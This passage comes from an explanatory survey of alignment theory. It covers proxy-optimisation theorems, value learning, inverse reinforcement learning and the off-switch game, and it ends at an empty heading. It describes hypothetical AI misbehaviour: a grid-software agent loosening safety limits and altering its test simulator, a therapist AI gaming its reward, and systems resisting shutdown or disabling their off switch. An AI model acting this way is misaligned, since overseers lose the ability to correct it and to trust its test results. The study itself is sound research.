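The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Maximising any U of this type leads to the frontier, because anywhere else the system could still increase one attribute without reducing the others. Cross and colleagues proved the converse for cases where the possible amounts of each attribute are bounded. Every point on the frontier is then the unique maximum of some U that rewards all the right attributes. The worst such a proxy can do is therefore to reduce V to its lowest value on the frontier.

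Their example is a system that runs a restaurant, buying ingredients and preparing meals on a fixed budget. Its utility function U depends on the number of meals and on customers' satisfaction, and the system has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but reduce satisfaction. One end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction. Some U are highest at that end, even though they always increase with satisfaction when other things are equal.

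In the two-good example, one small error in the trade-off destroyed all of V and another barely reduced it. The theorem places no limit on the trade-offs in U, so it can't distinguish these cases or show that small errors in trade-offs are dangerous.

This kind of proxy does give people some protection. A restaurant that served nobody and satisfied nobody would be worse than either end of the frontier, and optimising such a U never leads there. Optimising U can take V to the lowest value of any possible state only if the set of possibilities has an odd shape, such as a long thin diamond with a corner that has more of one attribute and less of the other than every other point.

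### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculated how much a proxy must convey about V before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy, or way of behaving, with the highest expected U. U depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, and the designers choose U before they know which outcomes will be attainable.

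The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- **An uninformed policy** is one chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of V. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Let *v*₀ be the average V of the best uninformed policy. This is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the agent.
- **An uninformed reward** is an objective chosen with no such knowledge, which a fully informed agent then maximises. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Let *w* be the average V under the best uninformed reward, and σ the standard deviation of V.

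Performance is catastrophic if the average V is below a threshold *c*, which can be anywhere between *w* + σ/2 and *v*₀. Marklund and colleagues have in mind a case where *w* is near zero and *v*₀ is much higher. But the definition also allows *c* to equal *v*₀, so a result slightly worse than doing nothing would then count as catastrophic.

They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its U rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. An incompetent agent would be much safer, since it probably couldn't get any change to the software accepted.

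The theorem gives a minimum for the information about V that U must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

I(V; U) ≥ (1/*p*) · KL(*c* ‖ *w* + σ/2).

I(V; U) is the mutual information between V and U, in bits. KL is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *c* and *w* + σ/2. *p* is the agent's best chance of bringing about one particular outcome, averaged over the possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest.

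A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose all outcomes are dealt at random into 1/*p* piles, and only one pile turns out to be attainable. The agent will take the outcome with the highest U in that pile. The designers don't know which pile it will be, so U must rank a safe outcome highest in most of them. The information needed for one pile doesn't help with the others. The KL term is the number of bits needed per pile, and 1/*p* is the number of piles.

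If *c* is 0.5 and *w* + σ/2 is 0.001, each pile needs about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the total is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome, a long record of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a plan covering enough outcomes would need millions or billions of these specifications. But picking out a safe outcome doesn't require describing it completely. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough. Half a gigabyte is tiny compared with the text developers use to train a language model, so the requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or *p* is much smaller than one in a billion.

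The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict the value of an almost identical one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *p* would still be tiny, assuming that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are.

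That assumption is doubtful for broad groups. An agent could almost always bring about some future in which the grid keeps running, even though it could almost never bring about a particular detailed future. If people's values sort outcomes into a few broad groups, *p* is close to 1 and the minimum falls to a few bits. Real values are presumably somewhere in between. The theorem is therefore strongest where a system can't generalise about value, and Grace's comparison with face generators was meant to show that learned systems can generalise.

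### Goldilocks' Law

A proxy with too little information for unlimited optimisation may still be useful under limited optimisation. Marklund and colleagues modelled this with an agent that chooses its policy at random from a distribution P and maximises

λ · E[U] − KL(P ‖ P₀).

P₀ gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a value of λ for which the average V exceeds *v*₀. It assumes that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite, and that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

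The agent that maximises this formula behaves like the Boltzmann optimiser, with λ as its power, so an example is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 1,000 options, all initially equally likely. Of these, 500 are worth 0.4, 499 are worth 0.6, and one is worth 0. U equals the true value of every option except the worthless one, for which U is 1.

| λ | Chance of the worthless option | Average V |
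|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 2.6% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 85% | 0.09 |
| 30 | 99.7% | 0.00 |

Moderate pressure helps because it moves the agent from the options worth 0.4 to the many worth 0.6. The agent is still unlikely to choose the single bad option at that level, but under strong pressure it does.

The theorem doesn't specify which λ to use, and the best value depends on errors the designers don't know about. It also guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, so the designers' own proxy may not be suitable. In the railway example, if all four settings are equally likely initially, any increase in the Boltzmann optimiser's power lowers the average V.

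### Treating means as ends

Cross and colleagues' spikes are artificial, but ordinary methods of learning from people can also introduce dangerous errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studied what happens when a system mistakes people's means for their ends. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike sweet food or want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which may keep cooking vegetables for a person who would much rather have healthier ice cream.

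The model has three states. An ordinary state is worth 0 per step, an intermediate state is worth −1, and the goal is worth a large amount *M*. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the ordinary state has a small probability ε of reaching the intermediate state, where it can stay or go on to the goal. From the goal it returns to the ordinary state. V is the average worth per step.

The intermediate state is unpleasant in itself but very promising, since the goal is one step away. Suppose a state's score under U is a mixture of its worth and its promise, with a share β for promise. Promise is the extra worth that an ideal agent could expect from that state onwards. With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy is to keep going round the loop, which gives a V of 0.97. But if β is only 3%, the intermediate state scores about 1.9 under U. Staying there forever then scores 1.9 per step, while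 the loop scores only 1.0. The agent therefore stays, and V is −1, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens for any fixed β above zero if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. The thresholds for *M* and ε depend on β, and in any particular version of this world a sufficiently small β does no harm. With the numbers above, the agent behaves perfectly if β is below about 2%.

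They also showed how reward learning could produce the mistake. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same state and take future prospects into account, but the learning method assumes they judge only immediate worth. With unlimited comparisons of this kind across all the states, U ends up measuring only promise, so β is 100%. Comparisons of longer sequences give a mixture.

The theorem covers only the three-state world, but the conditions it depends on are common. The best states must be hard to revisit, and some promising but poor state must be easy to stay in. The paper describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. If the AI's U rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI scores highest on U by repeating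 the one-minute exercise indefinitely, and the patient never recovers.

### How far the assumptions reach

Nearly all these results concern optimisation at or near its limit. The agents in Marklund and colleagues' theorems, apart from the one in Goldilocks' Law, find the best policy exactly. In the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Neth, and Cross and colleagues, the harm to V appears as optimisation approaches its limit, and no theorem shows how soon that happens. A recommendation service with limited abilities might never get past the first three rows of the table, where U and V rise together.

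A fixed U is also a restrictive assumption. Marklund and colleagues say that choosing the objective once, in advance, is clearly not optimal, since designers can give feedback while an agent works and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure about. They also point out that developers often train a system with rewards and then freeze it. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, and the theorems don't show whether it would behave as if it were.

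The theorems differ most in whether they show that bad proxies exist or that bad results are unavoidable. If Actual Balance holds, optimising any U that omits an attribute eventually does harm. The information bound likewise covers every proxy with too few bits. Cross and colleagues show only that at least one catastrophic proxy would pass each test. To say how likely training is to produce it, they would need to know which functions training favours. Assuming that training favours simple functions isn't enough, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe them, and they note that the choice of language can make a given function's probability as high or low as one likes.

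To see how much this matters, suppose training gets exactly one of the four railway ratings wrong, and both the misrated state and its new rating are random. The crash gets the highest rating only if it is the misrated state (one chance in four) and its new rating is above 0.9 (one in ten), so the probability is 2.5%.

In a larger world, some failure is more likely, but the result is unlikely to be the worst state. Suppose a railway has a million states, none worth more than 0.9, and training gives random ratings to 1% of them. About a thousand of the wrong ratings will be above 0.9, so the state with the highest U is almost certain to be a mistake. Choosing it does no better than picking a state at random, which may be bad, and the same happens when errors are independent and heavy-tailed. Optimising U reliably leads to the worst state only if the errors are concentrated on bad states.

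### MIRI's claims compared with the theorems

Soares relied on Russell's remark that an optimiser will often push the variables it ignores to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that it will always push them to their lowest possible values if every attribute competes for the same resources. That assumption fits Hibbard's machine, but it doesn't fit things people value that the system can leave alone without giving up any resources.

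The results give more qualified support to the thesis that value is fragile. The compactness theorem implies unlimited losses from leaving out one component, but only if V has no lowest value and the floors are low enough. Grace objected that Yudkowsky's examples concerned missing components, not slightly wrong ones. The restaurant example partly answers this objection by showing that a complete list of components isn't enough, and the three-state world shows that even a 3% error can be ruinous. Neither result shows that a well-trained system's errors would usually be of this kind.

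MIRI's warning about tests has the firmest support. Soares and Fallenstein argued that good test performance would not be enough to show that a system is safe, and the spike construction proves this for any test that samples states at random from a continuous world. The proof holds however unlikely the spike is, because the claim is about what tests can guarantee. Designers who want a guarantee need other knowledge, such as a limit on how sharply U can vary or an understanding of the system's inner workings.

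Taylor and colleagues claim that faulty objectives become more dangerous as systems become more capable. This is true of the recommendation service and of the example with 1,000 options, where the same U first helps and then does harm. But it isn't true of every proxy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, a more capable system can do more good with the same faulty objective.

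## Learning the objective from people

MIRI's researchers hoped to avoid fixing U in advance by having the machine learn what to pursue. Soares compares the task to recognising cats in a video. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out every cat, but programmers can build a system that learns to recognise cats from labelled examples. In value learning, designers likewise specify how the machine learns the goal from data.

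A cat recogniser sorts images, but a value learner has to rate outcomes, and it isn't obvious what a labelled outcome would look like. Soares and Fallenstein consider two possibilities. Designers could label states in the machine's own model of the world, but the labels may lose their meaning when the model changes. Or they could label observations, but then the machine must first work out which things in the world the labels describe.

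### Dewey's value learner

The agent in *Learning What to Value* has a set of candidates V₁, V₂ and so on for the true value V, and it chooses the action *a* with the highest

Σₕ P(*h* | *a*) · Σᵢ P(Vᵢ | *h*) · Vᵢ(*h*).

Here *h* is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, P(*h* | *a*) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a* now, and P(Vᵢ | *h*) is the weight that candidate Vᵢ should get given that whole history.

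Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that a visitor wants tea and 40% sure that they want coffee. The right drink is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 1 point. Pouring tea without asking has an expected value of 6. Asking and then serving what the visitor requests is worth 9, so the assistant asks.

This works only because the formula uses the weights the agent will have at the end of each history. If the assistant used its present weights, it would rate coffee at 4 even for a visitor who had just requested it. Asking would then be worth only 4.2, and the assistant would pour tea without asking. The post *value learners and wireheading* makes the same point with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich.

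Designers have to supply the candidates and a rule for how evidence changes their weights, and most of the difficulty of specifying V now lies in specifying that rule. If the rule counts every smile as proof that people are getting what they value, the agent has the same problem as Hibbard's machine. The agent estimates a formal target, T, which is the definition of value that the candidates and the rule jointly imply. More data can bring the learned objective U closer to T, but it can't correct any difference between T and V.

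The candidate utility functions also need a common scale. Multiplying every number in the coffee candidate by ten would not change the choices of the visitor it describes, but it would raise the value of pouring coffee unasked to 40 while leaving pouring tea at 6. Soares notes that uncertainty about which utility function is true closely resembles the problem of combining votes.

*What is ambitious value learning?* asks whether this kind of approach could work even in principle, given unlimited computing power and data. The data could include what a person would do in any simulated situation, with false memories of how they got there. The aim is to learn what people care about well enough to do better than they could themselves, rather than just imitate them. A commenter objected that "learn it from the data" is no simpler than a goal written by hand. Designers must still specify what counts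 as a human, what to do when people are inconsistent, and how to interpret their behaviour, and they can get any of these wrong.

Developers of language models now use indirection on a large scale when they train reward models for RLHF. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out a research programme based on learning rewards from feedback and lists Soares's paper among the work it builds on. Its stated aim is to make agents follow the user's intentions, which is narrower than serving human welfare. Developers also write principles for a model's behaviour and train the model to follow them, often by having another model judge its responses against those principles. Both methods differ from Dewey's formula but face the obstacles that MIRI's researchers identified.

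### What the training data leave open

Soares retells an old story about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. The researchers photographed empty woods on a sunny day and woods with tanks on the next day, which was cloudy. The program did very well on these photographs, even those held back for testing, but it failed on new ones because it had learned to detect brightness.

The story may well be a legend. Soares calls it a parable and cites a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but people tell it with different details and nobody seems to have found a record of the experiment. It still clearly illustrates how a test can share the faults of the training data. The held-back photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs, so testing on them couldn't show whether the system had learned to detect tanks or clouds.

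A value learner could make the same mistake. Suppose it learns from data in which happy people are labelled good and suffering people bad. One simple rule that fits the data is that human-shaped things are good if they proclaim their happiness, and animatronics would again satisfy it. Designers could easily forget to include a smiling doll labelled as worthless, because the point seems too obvious to state.

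A huge number of rules can fit the same data. Suppose everyone in the data shares 20 features, such as having a brain and living near sea level. A rule could require something to look happy and have some combination of these features, which gives 2²⁰ rules, or just over a million, that all fit the data perfectly. The machine can still find the right one by asking only 20 questions, each about a happy-looking thing that lacks one of the features.

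MIRI's researchers wanted machines to find such gaps and ask about them, a task they called ambiguity identification. This is harder with a detailed model of the world, which has vastly more features than the short list in the example. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only after its programmers have lost interest. To ask the important questions first, a system needs some information about what people care about. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or using information the machine already has about its operators.

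Language models have made this worry less pressing. Human writing contains a great deal about the difference between people and dolls, so a model trained on a large amount of it is unlikely to start by asking about the wind, though this knowledge may not control what the model does. The comparisons used in RLHF can still leave important ambiguities. If the better answers in the data are usually longer, those data don't show whether people value thoroughness or length. A written principle against padding would settle that case, but people can only write principles about confusions they have noticed. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still treats it as an open problem that a model can do well on its training objective and act unsafely in a different setting.

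### What a goal refers to when the world model changes

Even data with no gaps can lose their meaning, as they did for Soares's diamond-making machine when its new model of physics had no carbon atoms. Soares adds that such a machine might still act, and that its actions would depend on the tiny remaining probability that it lives in a universe where fundamental carbon atoms are hidden somewhere.

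The problem comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), a paper from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. An ontology here is the set of states or things in an agent's model. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its model may contain no atoms. A goal defined only in terms of observations would survive the switch, but it would give the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors.

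De Blanc's solution is to translate each state *s* of the new model into a probability distribution over states *t* of the old one. The agent can then calculate

U_new(*s*) = Σₜ P(*t* | *s*) · U_old(*t*).

To find a good translation, the method also constructs one in the opposite direction and tests the pair. Translating a state from one model into the other, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should lose little accuracy. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatches with KL divergence and searches for the translations that minimise the total.

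The test case is an agent in a corridor. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It thinks the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. Then it learns that there are five. The best result from ten runs of the search was this translation, with probabilities rounded:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | New utility |
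|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But the goal in this example is unusually easy to translate, because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If its goal had been to stand in the old cell 2, the new cell 3 would be worth about 0.5, and it is unclear whether that is what anyone meant. The method also compares models only by how they behave and what they predict the sensors will show, so it provides no basis for distinguishing a real sandwich from a perfect simulation of one.

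De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. Soares and Fallenstein thought a solution would need models with several levels, since people state their goals in terms of higher-level things and seldom think about their surroundings in terms of atoms. A system with such a model might work out again what each training label referred to whenever it found a better theory. Soares considered this promising but thought formalising it would require new ideas.

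Written principles avoid part of the problem because they use words like "harm" and "honesty", which don't depend on any particular theory of physics. A language model learns these words from how people use them, and people kept using them through several revolutions in physics. Ordinary usage gives less guidance about unfamiliar cases. People don't agree, for example, on whether a detailed simulation of a person can be harmed, and a system's answer could matter a great deal if it could run millions of such simulations. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

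### Inferring goals from behaviour

A machine with an accurate model of what its operators wanted could fill many of these gaps by itself. Soares and Fallenstein call this part of the problem operator modelling, and the best-known technique for it is inverse reinforcement learning. This technique starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well.

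Early methods assumed that the person behaves almost perfectly. Many later ones assume "noisy rationality", which means that people usually choose the better option and are more likely to slip when the options are close in value. For a choice between A and B, a standard version is

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is the person's reward function. If someone chooses A 88% of the time, the method concludes that A is worth 2 units more than B.

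This goes wrong when mistakes are systematic. A smoker who wants to quit may still accept 88% of the cigarettes that friends offer. Under the formula, the refusals count as slips and the acceptances as evidence that the smoker values smoking. More observations strengthen that conclusion.

Reward models for language models commonly use the same formula, with raters' choices between responses as the behaviour. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally accurate plain one 73% of the time. The reward model will score the flattering answer about 1 unit higher, whether the raters value flattery or are merely susceptible to it.

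### Goals and mistakes that produce the same behaviour

The natural remedy is to learn people's mistakes along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns R into a policy π, a choice of action for every situation. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, good and bad. The machine observes π and has to find a planner and reward function for which *p*(R) = π.

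Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the players show their cards and the better hand takes the money. The table lists two ordinary explanations for her call and three stranger ones that Armstrong and Mindermann use in their proofs.

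| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win money | She judges Bob's hand by the odds, expects to win, and calls |
| To flatter Bob by letting him win | She judges Bob's hand by his confidence, expects to lose, and calls |
| Nothing | She calls whatever her goals are |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what she does | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

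The first two goals are exact opposites, and a machine built to help Alice would need to determine which was hers. Watching her play more hands would not settle this, because the theorem holds even if the machine is given her action in every possible situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. In the simplest proof, the planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

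A machine that learns its objective from human behaviour could do great harm. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The machine can't rule out that function, because human behaviour is consistent with every reward function.

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, and a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the last three explanations in the table. These explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

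Favouring simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. If the reward function's sign is reversed and the planner seeks the lowest score instead of the highest, the policy stays the same and the program's length barely changes. A machine could therefore infer that a person who avoids pain wants it but is very bad at getting it.

### How much the result rules out

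Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the strange ones. It has to specify the size of every human bias, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for deciding.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Something in people's brains produces their behaviour, and the shortest description of that behaviour might well be based on their actual goals and habits of reasoning. The sensible pair would then be complex, but no more complex than any other. Physics suggests that this can happen, since the search for simple laws has been very successful even though a law that merely lists every event could also "explain" the history of the universe.

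Even so, the mirror-image pair remains possible. Physicists can accept any theory that predicts correctly, but a machine that acts on the reward function needs to have separated it correctly from the planner. Predictions can't test that separation, because all the planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour.

Another response is to use better evidence. Remarks like "I should be exercising instead of watching television" seem to identify a person's mistake directly, but speech is also behaviour, so a machine needs some reason to treat them as sincere rather than as attempts to impress someone. The machine could also examine how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad. Anyone who reads the code can tell what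 she wants, if the variables mean what their names suggest. Neurons have no such names, so reading goals from a brain requires something like ontology identification.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Value learning may therefore still be possible, but the theorem shows that designers have to put in assumptions that observation can't supply.

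Fairly modest assumptions may be enough to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in an approach that starts from noisy rationality and then adapts its model of the planner to fit a systematically irrational agent. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) investigates this kind of learning. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that a known bias can even make goals easier to infer. In one of its examples, a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their path doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference, but only to an observer who knows they are optimistic. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that the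 standard models of behaviour are known to be wrong in most applications, and investigates how wrong a model can be before the inferred goals become unreliable.

Written principles can be seen as normative assumptions in plain language. An instruction not to flatter users marks raters' taste for flattery as an error, which the system could not have learned from their choices alone. Written principles therefore improve on using behaviour as the only evidence, but someone has to recognise a bias before they can write a principle against it.

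Correctly separating a person's goals from their mistakes would raise another difficulty. If the person plans badly, a machine that maximises their reward function can often do better by making decisions for them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework cannot represent self-determination or mental integrity. A person may value making their own choices, including bad ones, but a machine would respect this only if it had learned that this was one of the person's goals.

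### What people would want on reflection

Soares thought that acting on operators' intentions might be enough for a concrete task, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions. It would not be enough if the operators didn't know what they wanted. One proposal for such cases is to follow people's extrapolated volition, which is what they would want with more knowledge and more time to reflect. This resembles John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two are consistent. A machine might predict what its operators would decide if they knew everything it knows, or if they had considered many moral arguments.

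Soares considered it hazardous for a machine to predict what someone would conclude after years of thought. One danger was invalid but persuasive arguments. The prediction itself could also do harm, because the machine might simulate the person so accurately that the simulation was sentient.

Reflection may also have no single end point. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant points out that someone who hears a convincing moral argument A but never hears B may end up with different goals from someone who hears only B. Another hopes that the order of arguments would rarely make something very important to a person completely unimportant, at least if nobody was trying to steer them. If this hope is wrong, "what people would want on reflection" doesn't identify a single T, and whoever designs the reflection process partly determines its result.

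A third participant proposes that the machine learn in two stages. It first learns how people want to live while they work out their values, perhaps somewhere safe where they can talk to others and nothing is trying hard to influence them. It then learns their full values only from lives of that kind. The machine doesn't need to find the best moral arguments, but the proposal assumes that people are right about the conditions in which they think well. The participant admits to being almost certainly mistaken about those conditions.

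### Whose welfare counts

Designers using any of these methods must also decide whose values the machine should learn. Soares argues that a system with great control over the future must serve all of humanity, and perhaps all sapient beings, not just its operators. He asks how such a system should resolve conflicts between preferences, and whether children, animals, future people and past people count, but he leaves these questions to philosophers.

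Observing people's choices more closely won't show a machine how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Suppose a town can build either a park, worth 3 to Ann and nothing to Ben, or a library, worth 2 to Ben and nothing to Ann. The park has the higher total. If the machine doubles all Ben's numbers, they still predict the same choices by Ben, but the library now wins by 4 to 3. Although the choice of scale is harmless when only one person is involved, it determines whose wishes prevail when there are two, and their separate choices don't reveal the right scale.

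Some of those affected by a system's decisions provide little or no evidence of what they want. Animals' behaviour reveals some of what they want, but they can't correct a mistaken interpretation. Future people provide no evidence because they haven't done anything yet. A system that learns only from its users' approval will take these groups into account only as far as its users do, even if its decisions affect them more than anyone.

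RLHF has the same limitation, since the comparisons come from whichever raters and users a developer consults. A written principle can mention animals or future generations, so it is a better way to include those who can't give feedback. But the people who write the principles still decide whom to mention and how much weight to give them. If they leave a group out, that group's welfare is missing from T, and even a system that learned T perfectly would ignore it.

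## Keeping a system uncertain about its objective and open to correction

Designers may discover only after they have started using a system that it has learned the wrong objective. They will then want to switch it off or change it. A system that maximises a fixed U usually has a reason to stop them, because it will achieve less U once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and others have proposed leaving the system unsure of what it should maximise, so that it can learn more about its objective when a person reaches for the switch.

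### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this proposal as a game between a person and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to maximise V, the true value to the person, but it is uncertain of the action's V.

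Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. The person knows which is true and chooses accordingly.

| Robot's choice | Result if the action is worth 10 | Result if the action is worth −20 | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The robot does best by waiting, because the person will block the action exactly when it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person chooses rationally, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result requires that the person's choice carry information about V. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing by waiting and would do better to act.

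The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth 10, waiting is worth only 0.2 more than acting. A small chance of human error can then reverse the decision. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the robot that is 70% sure still waits, since waiting is worth 5.7 and acting is worth 1. But for the robot that is 99% sure, waiting is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9.7, so it acts without waiting for the person.

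This is sometimes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about V are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² · *r* − |μ| · P(the person overrules the robot's best guess),

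where *r* is the average increase in the chance that the person allows the action for each extra unit of V. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first communicates a preference. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about its objective, because it would then often fail to tell useful actions from harmful ones. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

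### From U to T to V

In the game, the robot can learn about V only from the person's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being good and the person errs 10% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the robot could give up 1 unit of value to study the person and learn for certain what the action is worth, it would expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, more than the 5.7 it expects from waiting.

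Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It matters because learning brings U closer to T, the formal target the designers defined, but doesn't bring T closer to V.

In Yudkowsky's example, designers define value by reference to human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it is very unsure about T, the objective this definition implies. It treats people's behaviour as evidence about T, and heeds them if they warn that killing the housecat is bad. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and works out exactly what T is, which turns out to be giving people heroin. Someone shouting "stop!" now gives it no new information about T, so it carries on.

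T was wrong from the beginning. While the system was weak, its uncertainty happened to keep it away from the drugging plan, but that uncertainty disappeared as the system became more capable. A system that can foresee this may resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain, because staying on will let it finish learning and then pursue T.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example in which a system's objective is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People urge it to accept shutdown because they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks them what the colour is, and once they tell it, it doesn't need them any more and their argument for shutdown no longer holds.

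### Why more caution may not help

Designers could try to make the uncertainty last by choosing a T that even a superintelligent system could never fully work out. But if no observation can reduce the uncertainty, people's protests can't either, and the system again has no reason to listen to them. To defer, it has to believe that people's behaviour is evidence about T, and it can then expect to learn T by watching them.

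Another option is to have the system avoid anything that might be terrible under any plausible account of value. For this to be safe, the system's uncertainty must cover every case where T differs from V, and Yudkowsky expects that a system this uncertain might never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in situations that seemed safe. Any mistake in how they defined "safe" would be subject to Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a search to pick out errors.

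### Russell's reply

Astral Codex Ten published Russell's response along with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell says the paperclip story assumes a system that is certain of a very bad objective. This could happen only if its designers gave it a prior that ruled out everything except paperclips. With a broad prior, the system would move gradually towards what people want, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. People might also object to the system staying on to gather more information, so it would ask about that too, unless it was sure that observing was harmless.

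Russell argues that even if the prior excludes the exact truth, it may include something close. A system that maximised an objective giving people 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably still leave them far better off than their own efforts would. According to *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a discussion of Russell's book on this approach, he also wants systems to be able to add features of the world that their designers hadn't thought of.

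Yudkowsky replies that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would settle on something far from human values. He agrees that a rule for learning values could be much simpler than the values themselves, and that finding one would be real progress. But a system would need correcting only if its rule were faulty, and in that case it would not let anyone fix the rule.

Russell's 99.9% refers to the value people receive, and an objective can look almost right while delivering far less. In the two-good example, a proxy with both weights nearly right still destroyed all the value. If T does match V, a fully informed system that refuses to be switched off may be right to refuse. But people who see it refuse can't easily tell whether it is this system or the one in the heroin example.

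### When a sign error defeats deference

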